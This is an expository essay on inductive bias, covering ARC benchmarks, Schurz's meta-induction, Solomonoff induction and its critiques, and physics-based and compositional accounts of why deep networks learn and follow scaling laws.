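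Training networks on what young animals see allows a fairer comparison between the two. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) reports that networks trained on images from a chick's chamber learned to recognise an object from new viewpoints, as the chicks did. The study found the same for transformers, a more flexible type of network. Their training rewarded them for giving similar descriptions to images close together in time, which built in the assumption that what is in view usually stays the same for a moment.

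Chicks do more than recognise objects. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) put artificial agents in the chicks' virtual world, where they had to move around and form an attachment for themselves. Only some of them became attached to the object, and their results varied far more than the chicks' did. These agents lacked something that made the chicks' learning reliable.

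In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained neural networks on about 200 hours of video from a camera worn by one child. On average, their best networks reached about 70% of the performance of a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but were less focused on objects. The recordings began when the child was about six months old, and Spelke thinks infants already track objects by then. The results show that a child's experience from that age on contains enough information to learn a good deal about visual categories, but they don't show how a newborn begins.

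### The ARC tests

François Chollet, who had used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that all intelligence is specialised, based a test for machines on core knowledge. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. A fair comparison between people and machines therefore has to specify the knowledge they may start with. Chollet chose Spelke's systems because people everywhere should share them, and left out language and culture.

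The test, called ARC and later ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples, typically three, of an input grid and its output grid. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new input. A rule might be to move each shape until it touches another, or to keep only the most common shape. As in the number puzzle, a vast number of rules fit the examples. People usually find the intended one because they see the coloured cells as objects that can move, touch and be counted.

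Progress was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations, so its designer had supplied much of the relevant bias. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing. Chollet and colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 scored 3% in May 2025. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals players must discover by acting. At the test's launch, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every game and that leading models scored below 1%.

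By November 2026, AI models had scored highly on both newer tests. ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

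These scores show that a machine can solve problems designed around core knowledge without a hand-built system for objects or number, but not that it can do so starting with no prior knowledge. Large models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and pictures, which describe the world in terms of objects, places, numbers and goals. Developers can also train models on published ARC puzzles, and the early version of o3 had trained on most of the public training set. A model may therefore have acquired its priors from people who already had them. The gap of almost 30 points between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much performance can depend on the setup people provide.

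The scores also cannot show that the priors suit the world in general, because people wrote the puzzles to be solvable with core knowledge. A different bias would do better on a test built around teleporting objects. The scores do support the claim that any system must somehow acquire these expectations, or others that give the same answers, to succeed at tasks that people design around them.

That is much weaker than the claim that every capable learner needs core knowledge. TabPFN does well on tabular data without representing solid bodies or places. A robot that fetches hidden tools would do badly without something like object permanence, but V-JEPA's results suggest that the robot could learn this with a more general bias towards what is predictable.

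## From 2008: methods that compete with every available predictor

A chick's expectation that hidden objects stay put works only in a world where they do. Every bias depends on the world in this way, and Hume argued that we cannot establish in advance what the world is like. Two theories try to get around this problem. Each describes a method that does almost as well as the best predictor in some pool, whatever happens, though neither guarantees accurate predictions. Gerhard Schurz's meta-induction competes with a list of available methods, and the method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 competes with every computer program. Both keep regret low, where regret is a predictor's extra loss compared with a rival on the same data.

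### Following the methods with the best record

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction as the best available way to predict, even if it might fail. Schurz (2023) explains in *In Search for Optimal Methods* that this defence failed because nobody can rule out a clairvoyant who predicts better than any extrapolation from past events. Schurz's answer, which dates from 2008 and is the subject of a 2019 book, is to apply induction to methods instead of events. Someone who does this, a meta-inductivist, would follow the clairvoyant if the clairvoyant had the best record.

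Copying the method with the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose one method always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and the events alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. If we copy the first method whenever the two are tied, we predict 1 and see 0. The second method is now ahead, so we copy it, predict 0 and see 1, which restores the tie. We are wrong every time, although each method is right half the time.

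Schurz recommends a weighted average instead. In each round, every method predicts a number between 0 and 1 and suffers a loss in the same range, such as the distance between its prediction and the event. A method whose total loss so far is L has weight

exp(−ηL),

where η sets how strongly the record counts. In the alternating example the weights stay nearly equal, so the average prediction stays near 1/2 and loses about 1/2 per round, no worse than either method.

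*MetaCURL* (2024) restates the standard guarantee for this rule, which comes from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. With N methods and n rounds, the total regret against any of the methods is at most

ln N / η + ηn / 8.

The proof bounds the sum of the weights from below and above. The sum starts at N and never falls below the weight of the best method, exp(−ηL_best). In a round where the methods' weighted average loss is ℓ, the sum is multiplied by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8). Taking logarithms over all n rounds and rearranging gives the bound. The last step requires a convex loss, meaning the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the separate losses.

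The first term of the bound is the cost of not knowing at the start which method to trust, and a large η reduces it. The second is the cost of overreacting to luck, and a small η reduces that. For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the best compromise is η = √(8 ln 10 / 1000), or about 0.136. A method with 10 points less total loss than another then has 3.9 times its weight, and one with 50 points less has almost 900 times its weight. Each term comes to about 17, so the total regret is at most 34, and the average regret per round is at most

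√(ln 10 / 2000) ≈ 0.034.

The bound rises only to 0.083 with a million methods instead of ten, and it falls to 0.0034 with 100,000 rounds instead of 1,000. A forecaster who does not know the number of rounds in advance has to adjust η along the way. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound for this case that comes to 0.048 in the example, while the formula that Schurz uses gives 0.085. All these bounds approach zero as the number of rounds grows, and Schurz's result also holds if the pool of methods grows, provided that it grows more slowly than exponentially.

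A forecaster who must answer 0 or 1 cannot give an average, but can instead choose at random, with probabilities that match the weights. The guarantee then covers only the expected loss, and only if the events do not react to the random choices. Schurz considers this restriction unacceptable for an answer to Hume. He proposes a group of forecasters who divide their answers in proportion to the weights. With k forecasters, rounding adds at most 1/(2k) to the group's average regret, or 0.01 for a group of 50.

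### What a good record justifies

The bound does not favour ordinary induction, since the pool of predictors can include astrologers and prophets. Schurz therefore adds the empirical claim that scientific induction has had a much better record than its rivals, so by meta-induction we should continue to favour it. He argues that this is not circular, because the proof of the bound assumes nothing about the future.

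The bound justifies a policy of following methods with good records, but it gives no reason to believe that the method with the best record will be right about the next event. Suppose science beats astrology for 1,000 rounds and then loses to it for the next 1,000. The bound holds throughout, because it compares total losses and meta-induction gradually shifts its weight between the methods as their records change.

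Goodman's riddle makes this clearer, because a method that follows ordinary induction until today and predicts the opposite from tomorrow has exactly the same record as ordinary induction. When the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji raised this problem, Schurz replied that nobody uses such methods and that people can keep track of only finitely many. Schurz also pointed to a stronger result. If the pool contains ordinary induction and its opposite, a variant of meta-induction can compete with every method that switches between them, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This limits how far we could fall behind such a method in the long run, but it does not show that ordinary induction will work tomorrow.

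### Does meta-induction need a prior?

The bound seems to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems. Schurz (2016) set out to reconcile the two in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*. Wolpert later applied the theorems to every rule for combining the predictions in a pool. Every such rule is wrong half the time when averaged over all sequences of 0s and 1s, or over all priors.

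Both results can hold at once. Suppose ten methods guess 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Each has an expected average loss of 0.5, and so does the meta-inductivist. But the luckiest of the ten will typically have an average loss of about 0.476, which gives the meta-inductivist an average regret of about 0.024. This is within the bound of 0.034, although the meta-inductivist has learned nothing about the coin.

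Wolpert accepts the bound but classifies it as a head-to-head result, like the finding that one search algorithm can beat another by a wide margin on some problem without ever losing to it by as much. Standard Bayesian decision theory ranks methods by their expected loss, so Wolpert concludes that such a result gives no reason to prefer one method to another and that Schurz has not solved Hume's problem. Wolpert adds that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and rarely revise them, so a guarantee for someone who reweights a large pool of predictors after every observation has little bearing on real science.

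Schurz (2023) replied in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that Wolpert's theorems do depend on a prior, the one that makes all sequences equally likely. Averaging over all priors only brings it back at a higher level. As an example, Schurz averages over every possible probability p that an event is 1, which gives

∫ p dp = 1/2.

This example works for one event but not for several. If the same unknown p governs two events, the chance that both are 1 is ∫ p² dp = 1/3, so the chance that the second is 1 given that the first is 1 is 2/3, and this average therefore allows learning. Schurz's conclusion still holds for the average that Wolpert uses, which covers all priors over whole sequences.

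Wolpert had also accused Schurz of favouring a different prior, in which all frequencies of 1s are equally likely. He objected that statistical physics succeeds by treating all arrangements as equally likely. Schurz denied favouring any single prior and added that philosophers use "prior" to mean a degree of belief held before any evidence. Measurements of physical frequencies, he argued, cannot contradict such a belief.

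For the long run, Schurz points out that the uniform prior gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which meta-induction ends up ahead of the methods it dominates, even though there are uncountably many of them. For the short run, he argues that meta-induction does well where events have a pattern and avoids heavy losses where they have none, though it incurs a small regret. Once a meta-inductivist can see the predictions of anti-cross-validation, it becomes one more method in the pool, so Wolpert's example, in which it beats cross-validation under some priors, does not refute the bound.

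The bound therefore needs no prior, since it holds for every sequence. Priors matter when we ask how valuable low regret is. Someone who considers all sequences equally likely expects the same loss from every method, and so has no reason to use meta-induction. But wanting to avoid falling far behind the best available method is a good reason to use it, whatever the sequence. Meta-induction thus offers an answer to how to choose among methods, though the methods in its pool limit how well it can do.

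### Kolmogorov complexity

Solomonoff's theory puts every possible program in the pool. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, used it against the no-free-lunch theorems. They argued that a uniform average consists almost entirely of problems without any structure, which are no more interesting than predicting coin tosses. Kolmogorov complexity makes this precise. Let U be a universal computer, which can run any program, and let ℓ(p) be the length of a program p in bits. The complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

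C(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }.

A string of a million 1s has a very short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, because there are too few short programs. To shorten a string of n bits by at least 20 bits, we need a program of at most n − 20 bits. There are

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−20) = 2^(n−19) − 1

of these, and each outputs at most one string. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so fewer than one in 2^19, or 524,288, can be shortened by 20 bits. The same count applies to functions that assign one of two labels to n inputs, since each is a string of n labels.

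The complexity of a string depends on the computer, but the invariance theorem limits by how much. If U and V are universal computers, some program for U translates V's programs, so no string's complexity on U exceeds its complexity on V by more than the length of that translator. A translator of 10,000 bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can matter more than anything else for a string of 100 bits.

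### The universal prior

Solomonoff turned program length into a prior. Imagine a universal computer that reads its program one bit at a time and can add to its output but never erase it. We feed it coin tosses. A particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−20), or about one in a million, and shorter programs come up more often. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x, so

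M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers the programs that produce x, and each program stops at the last bit needed to do so. To predict the next bit, we compare M(x0) with M(x1). After a long run of 0s, for instance, a program that continues the run can be shorter than one that also has to specify where the run ends.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that M is also a weighted average of predictors, like the one in meta-induction but with infinitely many members. If predictor i gives x the probability νᵢ(x) and has prior weight wᵢ, then

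M(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x).

This leads directly to a bound for the log loss, which charges a predictor log₂(1/p) bits when it gave probability p to what happened. A prediction of 1/2 costs one bit, and a prediction of 1/4 costs two. Losses over a sequence add up to log₂(1/ν(x)). Since M(x) includes the term wᵢ νᵢ(x) and no term is negative, M(x) ≥ wᵢ νᵢ(x), and therefore

log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/νᵢ(x)) + log₂(1/wᵢ).

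M's total loss can therefore exceed that of a predictor with prior weight 2^(−20) by at most 20 bits, on any data of any length. Suppose that predictor gives a probability of 90% to every bit that occurs. After 1,000 bits its loss is 152 bits, so M's is at most 172, while a predictor that always gives 1/2 has a loss of 1,000. After a million bits, M's excess loss is still at most 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per prediction.

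Lattimore and Hutter used a version of M as the prior over labelling problems. They proved that some learner has an expected off-training-set error below 1/2 if the total number of inputs is large enough and all but a fixed number of them are in the training set. When all the training labels are 1, this learner predicts 1 everywhere else. As the number of inputs grows, the function that is 1 everywhere keeps a fixed share of the prior, while the share of functions that are 1 on the training set but not everywhere shrinks towards zero, because their descriptions must include the exceptions. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak" because it does not show how large the advantage is.

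They also studied a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its examples. They found that it needs well-chosen examples, because it can fail even on a simple target when the examples come from only one part of the domain. In their illustration, the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, and the label is the first bit. If the learner sees only the first eight strings, from 0000 to 0111, the simplest consistent rule is that every label is 0, which is wrong for the other eight. If coin tosses decide which strings the learner sees, it will very probably find the right rule.

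### No computer can run it

Putnam's construction also works against computable predictors that give probabilities. If we always choose a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2, it loses at least one bit at every step. Some program predicts the same sequence with no loss, so after 1,000 steps the regret is at least 1,000 bits. Therefore, unlike Solomonoff's predictor, no computable predictor can keep its regret bounded against every other computable predictor.

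Solomonoff induction escapes Putnam's argument because it is not computable. No program can list exactly those programs that always give an answer, so M also includes programs that may stop giving answers. A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, and the approximations to this ratio can rise and fall, with no indication of how close they are to the limit. Sterkenburg points out that anyone using the method must decide when to stop. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction, only definitions that come close in one respect or another.

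### Simple in which language?

The choice of computer is a second problem. We can build a universal computer that outputs the values of the cubic rule from the number puzzle if the first bit of its program is 0. If the first bit is 1, it runs the rest of the program on an ordinary computer. Every ordinary program becomes one bit longer, so the regret bounds hardly change, but the cubic rule now has half the prior weight. If the rule f(x) = x takes 20 bits on the ordinary computer, it takes 21 on the new one. Both rules fit the three examples, so the cubic rule still outweighs f(x) = x by about a million to one, and the learner predicts that f(0) is 9.

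Defenders answer that enough data will correct a poor choice of language, and that computable approximations can deal with incomputability. As Sterkenburg reports, the philosopher Sven Neth showed in 2023 that they cannot combine these answers. Ideal predictors with different universal priors are guaranteed to agree eventually, but two computable approximations may never do so.

Sterkenburg's main criticism is that simplicity contributes nothing to the proof. The bound holds because M dominates every rival, meaning that M(x) is always at least a fixed fraction of the probability that rival gives to x. This requires only that each rival have some positive weight. If we swapped the weights of a 20-bit program and a 40-bit one, the 40-bit program could outperform the predictor by at most 20 bits and the 20-bit program by at most 40, and the predictor would be just as universal. Sterkenburg also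 cites a theorem that any computable choice of positive weights yields the same class of universal priors, so defining the class by short programs is only one way to describe it.

Long programs must have less weight only in a limited sense. Since the weights add up to at most 1, no more than about a million programs can have a weight of 2^(−20) or more, so all but finitely many long programs fall below that level. But those million could be any programs, and could include the cubic rule. Sterkenburg's criticism therefore seems right that the theorem supports including many hypotheses, but not preferring the ones we find simple.

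### From simplicity to accessibility

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning, since any prior becomes a preference for short descriptions in a suitable language. They propose favouring predictors accessible from the information we already have. Like Schurz, they argue that it does not matter if our predictions are worse than those of a method we could never have used.

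Their example of accessibility is the text of *Hamlet*. Someone with no other resources needs the whole text, someone with a decompression program needs only a compressed file, someone with an internet connection needs a one-line command, and someone who has memorised the play needs its title. The text is more accessible when the pointer to it is shorter. But more data does not always help. A library of every possible book contains *Hamlet*, but directions to the right shelf would be about as long as the play.

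Formally, they give the universal computer an extra tape q that holds all this background information, and write M^q for the universal prior of a computer that can read q. The tape also holds the programming languages we already have, so a program in one of them needs only a short pointer to that language. This makes the choice of language much less arbitrary, because q records the languages and tools a learner actually has.

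Their regret theorem compares M^q with any predictor μ_p, where p is the predictor's code. On every string of data x,

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c.

L is the total log loss, and c is a constant that depends only on the basic computer. MI^q(p : x) is the information that p contains about the data beyond what is already in q. It is equal to

log₂ [ M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ],

the number of bits that the universal predictor would save on x if it could read p as well as q. In words, a rival can do substantially better than M^q only if its code already contains information about the data that we lack.

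The proof of the bound has two steps. A universal predictor that can read p can also run it, so it loses at most c bits more than μ_p. Without p, its loss is higher by MI^q(p : x), by definition. Suppose that M^q loses 500 bits on some data and would lose 480 if it could also read p. Then μ_p can beat M^q by at most 20 + c bits.

This improves on the bound from prior weights. A rival whose code includes a million random bits has a prior weight of about 2^(−1,000,000), so the older bound allows it to gain a million bits. But random bits contain no information about the data, so the new bound is small. A rival whose code contains next year's share prices would have a large advantage, and no method could prevent this.

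Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that if an r-bit program uses q and random numbers to write the code of a new predictor, that code contains on average at most about r bits of additional information about the data. An engineer using a short program can therefore pass on the information in q, or add some by luck, but cannot reliably design a predictor much better than M^q.

### What accessibility leaves open

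The theorem does not imply that M^q will predict well, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. If the data were coin tosses, M^q and every accessible rival would lose about one bit per toss. They offer the theorem as a response to the meta-level counting argument, which holds that past problems alone cannot justify a bias for the next one. Their answer is that we can know the limits of our own methods without knowing that the world has any structure. This explains why we should not expect to do much better than M^q, but not why people and machines predict so well. Their success also requires the data to have patterns that short programs with access to q can express.

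The theorem also does not determine how a learner should use its past data. Suppose a learner has seen a million 0s and must predict the next bit. If it treats the 0s as the beginning of one long sequence, it becomes almost certain that another 0 will follow. If it stores them on q and starts a new sequence, the probability it gives to a 1 stays above some fixed positive value however many 0s it has seen. The theorem guarantees low total regret over all the data for the first approach and low regret within each new sequence for the second, but which approach predicts the next bit better depends on the world.

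The guarantee covers only the log loss, which allows a predictor to hedge. With zero-one loss, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which a learner that guesses the likelier bit under M^q is wrong every time. One of the two trivial rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time on the same sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that this sequence is unlike anything natural, since constructing it requires M^q itself. The reply is plausible, but it relies on the kind of assumption about the world that the theorem was meant to avoid.

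Finally, the theory ignores computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with unlimited computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In practice, a method that takes centuries to find is as inaccessible as one that requires unknown data, so the theory must include time limits before it can describe real learners.

### Networks trained on random programs

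Neural networks can still be trained to approximate Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues recount that in 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network on the output of random programs with a time limit, using no real data. The network learned to approximate Solomonoff's predictions from the sequence it was given. This resembles training networks on synthetic tables, but with random programs in place of random causes and effects. In 2026 Aditya Cowsik and colleagues extended the approach by letting the program generator develop together with the network. Peter Shaw and colleagues trained a network to approximate a related principle, minimum description length, which prefers the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data.

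These projects show that the theory can guide the design of training data. They are weaker evidence that the networks succeed because of Solomonoff's optimality. Sterkenburg argues that for any computable method we can choose a universal computer on which it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, so we learn little from calling a method an approximation. Every computable approximation also loses the universality that made the ideal attractive. Approximations differ in their particular biases, which researchers have to study directly.

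Ebtekar and colleagues also point out that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, fitting sequences from the universal prior cannot by itself explain why these networks do well on new sequences. Part of the explanation must be a bias the networks had before they saw any data.

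## From 2016: locality and composition as reasons the world is learnable

Meta-induction and Solomonoff's method predict well only if some predictor in their pools does, and that depends on what the world is like. Since about 2016, several physicists and mathematicians have argued that physics makes the world learnable, because things mostly affect what is next to them and large things consist of smaller ones. Functions with these features take far fewer parameters to describe than arbitrary functions of the same inputs.

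### Energy functions with few coefficients

There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades. An arbitrary function from these images to the probability of showing a cat would need a separate entry for each image, yet networks with a few million parameters recognise cats well. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, attribute this partly to physics.

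In statistical physics, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. We can therefore treat −ln p(x) as the energy of any data x, including photographs. If a network can compute an image's energy assuming it shows a cat, and again assuming it shows a dog, it can use Bayes's rule to decide between them. The question is then how many numbers it takes to specify an energy function.

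Suppose a microphone records 1,000 air pressures, measured so that their average is zero. If the energy is quadratic, specifying it takes 500,501 numbers: a constant and a coefficient for every product of two readings, including squares. If only neighbouring readings interact, 2,000 numbers remain. If the coefficients are also the same at every moment, three remain: the constant, a coefficient for squares and a coefficient for neighbouring pairs.

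Lin and colleagues give physical reasons to expect each simplification. The energy functions of physics usually have degree two to four, effects spread from neighbour to neighbour, and the laws are the same in different places. They add that complicated data often arise in a series of simple steps. In their example, about ten cosmological parameters determine the pattern of density in the early universe. That pattern determines the background radiation that reaches us, which eventually produces a trillion telescope readings. They prove that if each step depends only on the one before, the best inference from the readings back to the parameters can undo the steps one at a time.

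They acknowledge that if we observe only some of the variables in a simple system, or scramble them, the result will usually be complicated, so they claim only that simple energy functions are much more common in practice than a uniform prior would suggest. The argument also takes the laws of physics as given, so, like Quine's appeal to natural selection, it can help explain why induction works but cannot justify it.

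### Multiplication in one layer or many

A network can carry out a series of steps in a series of layers. To show what happens when it has only one hidden layer between input and output, Lin and colleagues considered multiplication. Two numbers are easy to multiply because

uv = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²) / 4.

An artificial neuron applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum of its inputs, and a smooth curve looks like a parabola near a point where it bends. Neurons can therefore approximate squares, and two squares are enough to multiply two numbers, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Two neurons supply the squares, and two more, with the signs of their inputs reversed, cancel the linear part of the curve. Four neurons can thus multiply two numbers as accurately as we like.

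The same method multiplies n numbers in one hidden layer, but it needs 2^n neurons, one for every pattern of plus and minus signs. Lin and colleagues prove that no network of this kind can use fewer. A deep network can multiply the numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. For 32 numbers it needs 31 multiplications, or 124 neurons, while the single layer needs 4,294,967,296.

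The gap depends on the inputs as well as the function. If every input is 0 or 1, the product is 1 only when all the inputs are 1, so a single neuron can compute it by checking whether the inputs add up to n.

### Functions built as trees

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, reviewed theorems that cover a much wider class of functions. Let ε be the largest error we will accept, and let m measure smoothness, as the number of times we can differentiate the function and still get bounded results. For a general function of n variables, a network with one hidden layer needs about

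ε^(−n/m)

units. The exponential growth with n is an example of the curse of dimensionality. Now suppose that the function has the form of a binary tree, in which functions of two variables combine the inputs in pairs, further functions combine those results, and so on up to a single output. A deep network with the same structure needs only about

(n − 1) · ε^(−2/m)

units. With n = 8, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 100,000,000 and the second gives 700, ignoring constants in both.

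Counting points on a grid explains these numbers. Recording a gradually changing function of two variables to an accuracy of 0.1 takes roughly 10 × 10 = 100 points, and a function of eight variables takes roughly 10^8. A tree with eight inputs contains seven functions of two variables, so about 700 points are enough. Small errors at the bottom of the tree cause only small errors at the top, because a small change in a smooth function's input changes its output only slightly. The network must contain the tree's connections but does not have to match the tree exactly.

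Extreme smoothness would have a similar effect. If m were 8 instead of 1, the general formula would give only 10 units. But Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, considers it implausible that real tasks become smoother in proportion to their number of inputs, since a photograph may have millions. Photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, but even that part has too many dimensions. One estimate puts the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 50, and in 50 dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest example takes about 2^50, or roughly a quadrillion, times as many examples.

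Poggio and colleagues also tested which part of a convolutional network's design matters for images. Each unit in such a network receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and units at different positions normally share the same weights, so the same rule applies at every position. They trained one convolutional network with shared weights and one without on the CIFAR10 photographs, and both did much better than networks whose units received input from the whole layer below. Restricting units to small patches therefore helped even without shared weights.

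These theorems concern how many units a network needs to represent a function, not how many examples it needs to learn it, and the two numbers can differ enormously. If every input is 1 or −1, the product of the inputs is the parity function on which pruning did badly in Schaffer's tests. A small tree of multiplications computes it exactly, but networks that learn by gradual adjustment cannot find that tree efficiently.

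### The random hierarchy model

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) directly studied how many examples a network needs to learn an artificial task called the random hierarchy model. Each class has several alternative descriptions in terms of high-level features, much as a picture of an animal might consist of a head and a body. Each feature in turn has several alternative descriptions in terms of lower-level features, and so on down to the symbols that the network receives. Alternative descriptions of the same feature are synonyms, and no description stands for two different features. The researchers chose these descriptions at random.

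Suppose there are 10 classes and three levels with 10 features each, and every class and every feature above the lowest level can be described by any of 10 synonymous pairs of features from the next level down. An item then has eight symbols. Generating it from its class takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among 10 synonyms, so there are 10 × 10^7 = 100 million possible items. These are all the possible strings of eight symbols, so the only structure is in how the labels depend on the inputs.

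In the experiments, networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible items. With n_c classes, m synonyms and L levels, deep networks needed only about

n_c · m^L,

or 10,000 in the example. A fourth level would raise this to 100,000, while the number of possible items would rise to 10^16.

The formula comes from comparing signal with noise. Because the rules are random, a given pair of symbols is more common in some classes than in others, and the typical difference here is about 32%. Among 10,000 examples, only about ten will belong to a given class and have a given pair in a given position. A count of ten typically varies by about √10, which is also 32%. Chance variation therefore hides the differences between classes when there are many fewer examples, but the differences can be detected when there are more. Synonyms can then be identified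 because, within any class, they occur as often as each other. A network that treats synonyms alike has reduced eight symbols to four features, and can repeat the process. Cagnetta and colleagues found that trained networks became insensitive to swapped synonyms at about the same number of examples at which their accuracy improved.

They then changed the rules so that every pair was equally common in every class. The task was still a hierarchy of small parts, and the networks' structure still matched it, but the networks did little better than guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible items. Parity is the simplest case of this version. Composition therefore isn't enough for learning from a reasonable number of examples. Each part must also provide some evidence about the whole on its own, as a pointed ear makes it more likely that a picture shows a cat.

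It is harder to tell how well the model describes real data. For CIFAR10, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, and so estimated that a network needs between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples. Modern networks do need a number in this range, but the range is wide and nobody has measured the number of synonyms in real images.

Favero offers a more specific test using diffusion models, which produce images or text by removing noise step by step. According to Favero's theory, data with a hierarchy of parts should cause an abrupt change partway through this process, and such a change appeared in experiments with both images and text. Diffusion models can also learn hierarchical artificial grammars, and the number of examples they need grows as a power of the item's length, not exponentially.

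### Learning curves

A neural network's error often falls roughly as a power law as its training set grows. Word frequencies and image spectra also follow approximate power laws, so many researchers suspect a connection. The example of a learner that only memorises shows how the power laws in data and in error could be connected.

Suppose the learner stores the label of every item it sees, and the item of rank r occurs with probability proportional to 1/r². After n examples, it has probably seen the items with probabilities above about 1/n, those with ranks up to about √n. The remaining items have total probability about 1/√n, so 100 times as many examples reduce the error to a tenth. But the learner's off-training-set error never improves, so a steadily falling learning curve alone is not evidence of a good inductive bias.

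In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) credit Hutter with deriving scaling curves in 2021 for learners that store tables. They also describe a 2023 proposal by Michaud and colleagues that networks acquire separate units of knowledge whose usefulness follows Zipf's law. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney (2022) derived a similar result from power laws in the spectrum of the data and found that improvement stops where the spectrum ends.

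For text, the hierarchy may affect learning more than how often each rule is used. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) extends the random hierarchy model to rules whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. In next-symbol prediction, the exponent of the learning curve for large training sets depends on the hierarchy and not on the Zipf exponent.

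The 2026 theory uses two measurements of real text. The first is how much earlier words help. As the number n of earlier tokens increases, the avoidable uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, which is as n^(−β). In a training text of P tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of about 1/√P, so a network can detect real ones only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If it makes good use of everything within that distance, its avoidable loss falls as

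P^(−γ/(2β)).

Suppose, for illustration, that β = 1. With 100 times as much text, the noise falls to a tenth, so the network can use context from ten times as far back. If γ = 0.325, the value for the short-story collection TinyStories, the avoidable loss falls by a factor of 10^0.325, or about 2.1.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks of several designs on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles, and the learning curves closely matched the formula. This is good evidence for the theory, with two reservations. First, long contexts almost never repeat, so they could not measure γ by counting and instead estimated it from the losses of trained networks. Second, TinyStories consists of text written by earlier language models. The theory also assumes that the network quickly learns to use the context within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues do not expect this of shallow networks, so the exponent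 depends on the learner's bias as well as the text.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) show in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. They connected about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 links and trained small transformers to predict the next point in random walks along the links. Neither the network nor the walks contained power laws, but the loss still fell as a power of the number of examples, and a power law fitted at least 50 times better than an exponential curve. They also trained transformers on real web text and on simplified versions of it. The exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5 even when the text reproduced only the frequencies of adjacent pairs of tokens. Long-range correlations therefore cannot be the only source of such curves, though they may determine the exponent for the texts that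 Cagnetta and colleagues studied.

### Correlations among three or more pixels

In photographs, as in the random hierarchy model, the useful evidence may lie in combinations of parts. Scrambling an image's Fourier phases preserves the correlations between pairs of pixels but makes its objects unrecognizable. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks classify images by using correlations among three or more pixels. They converted handwritten digits to black and white and plotted, for each digit, how often two pixels at a given distance and direction were both white. When they added a third pixel at a fixed offset, the plots distinguished the digits much better, such as sevens from fours. They did not measure a classifier's accuracy, so the plots show that the information exists but not that networks use it.

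They doubt the explanation based on simple energy functions. Functions that detect correlations among many pixels are probably complicated, and they see no clear route from the polynomials of physics to recognising dogs. Lin and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because many simple steps in sequence can produce a very complicated function. But they do not show that the steps from a dog to its photograph are simple enough to undo.

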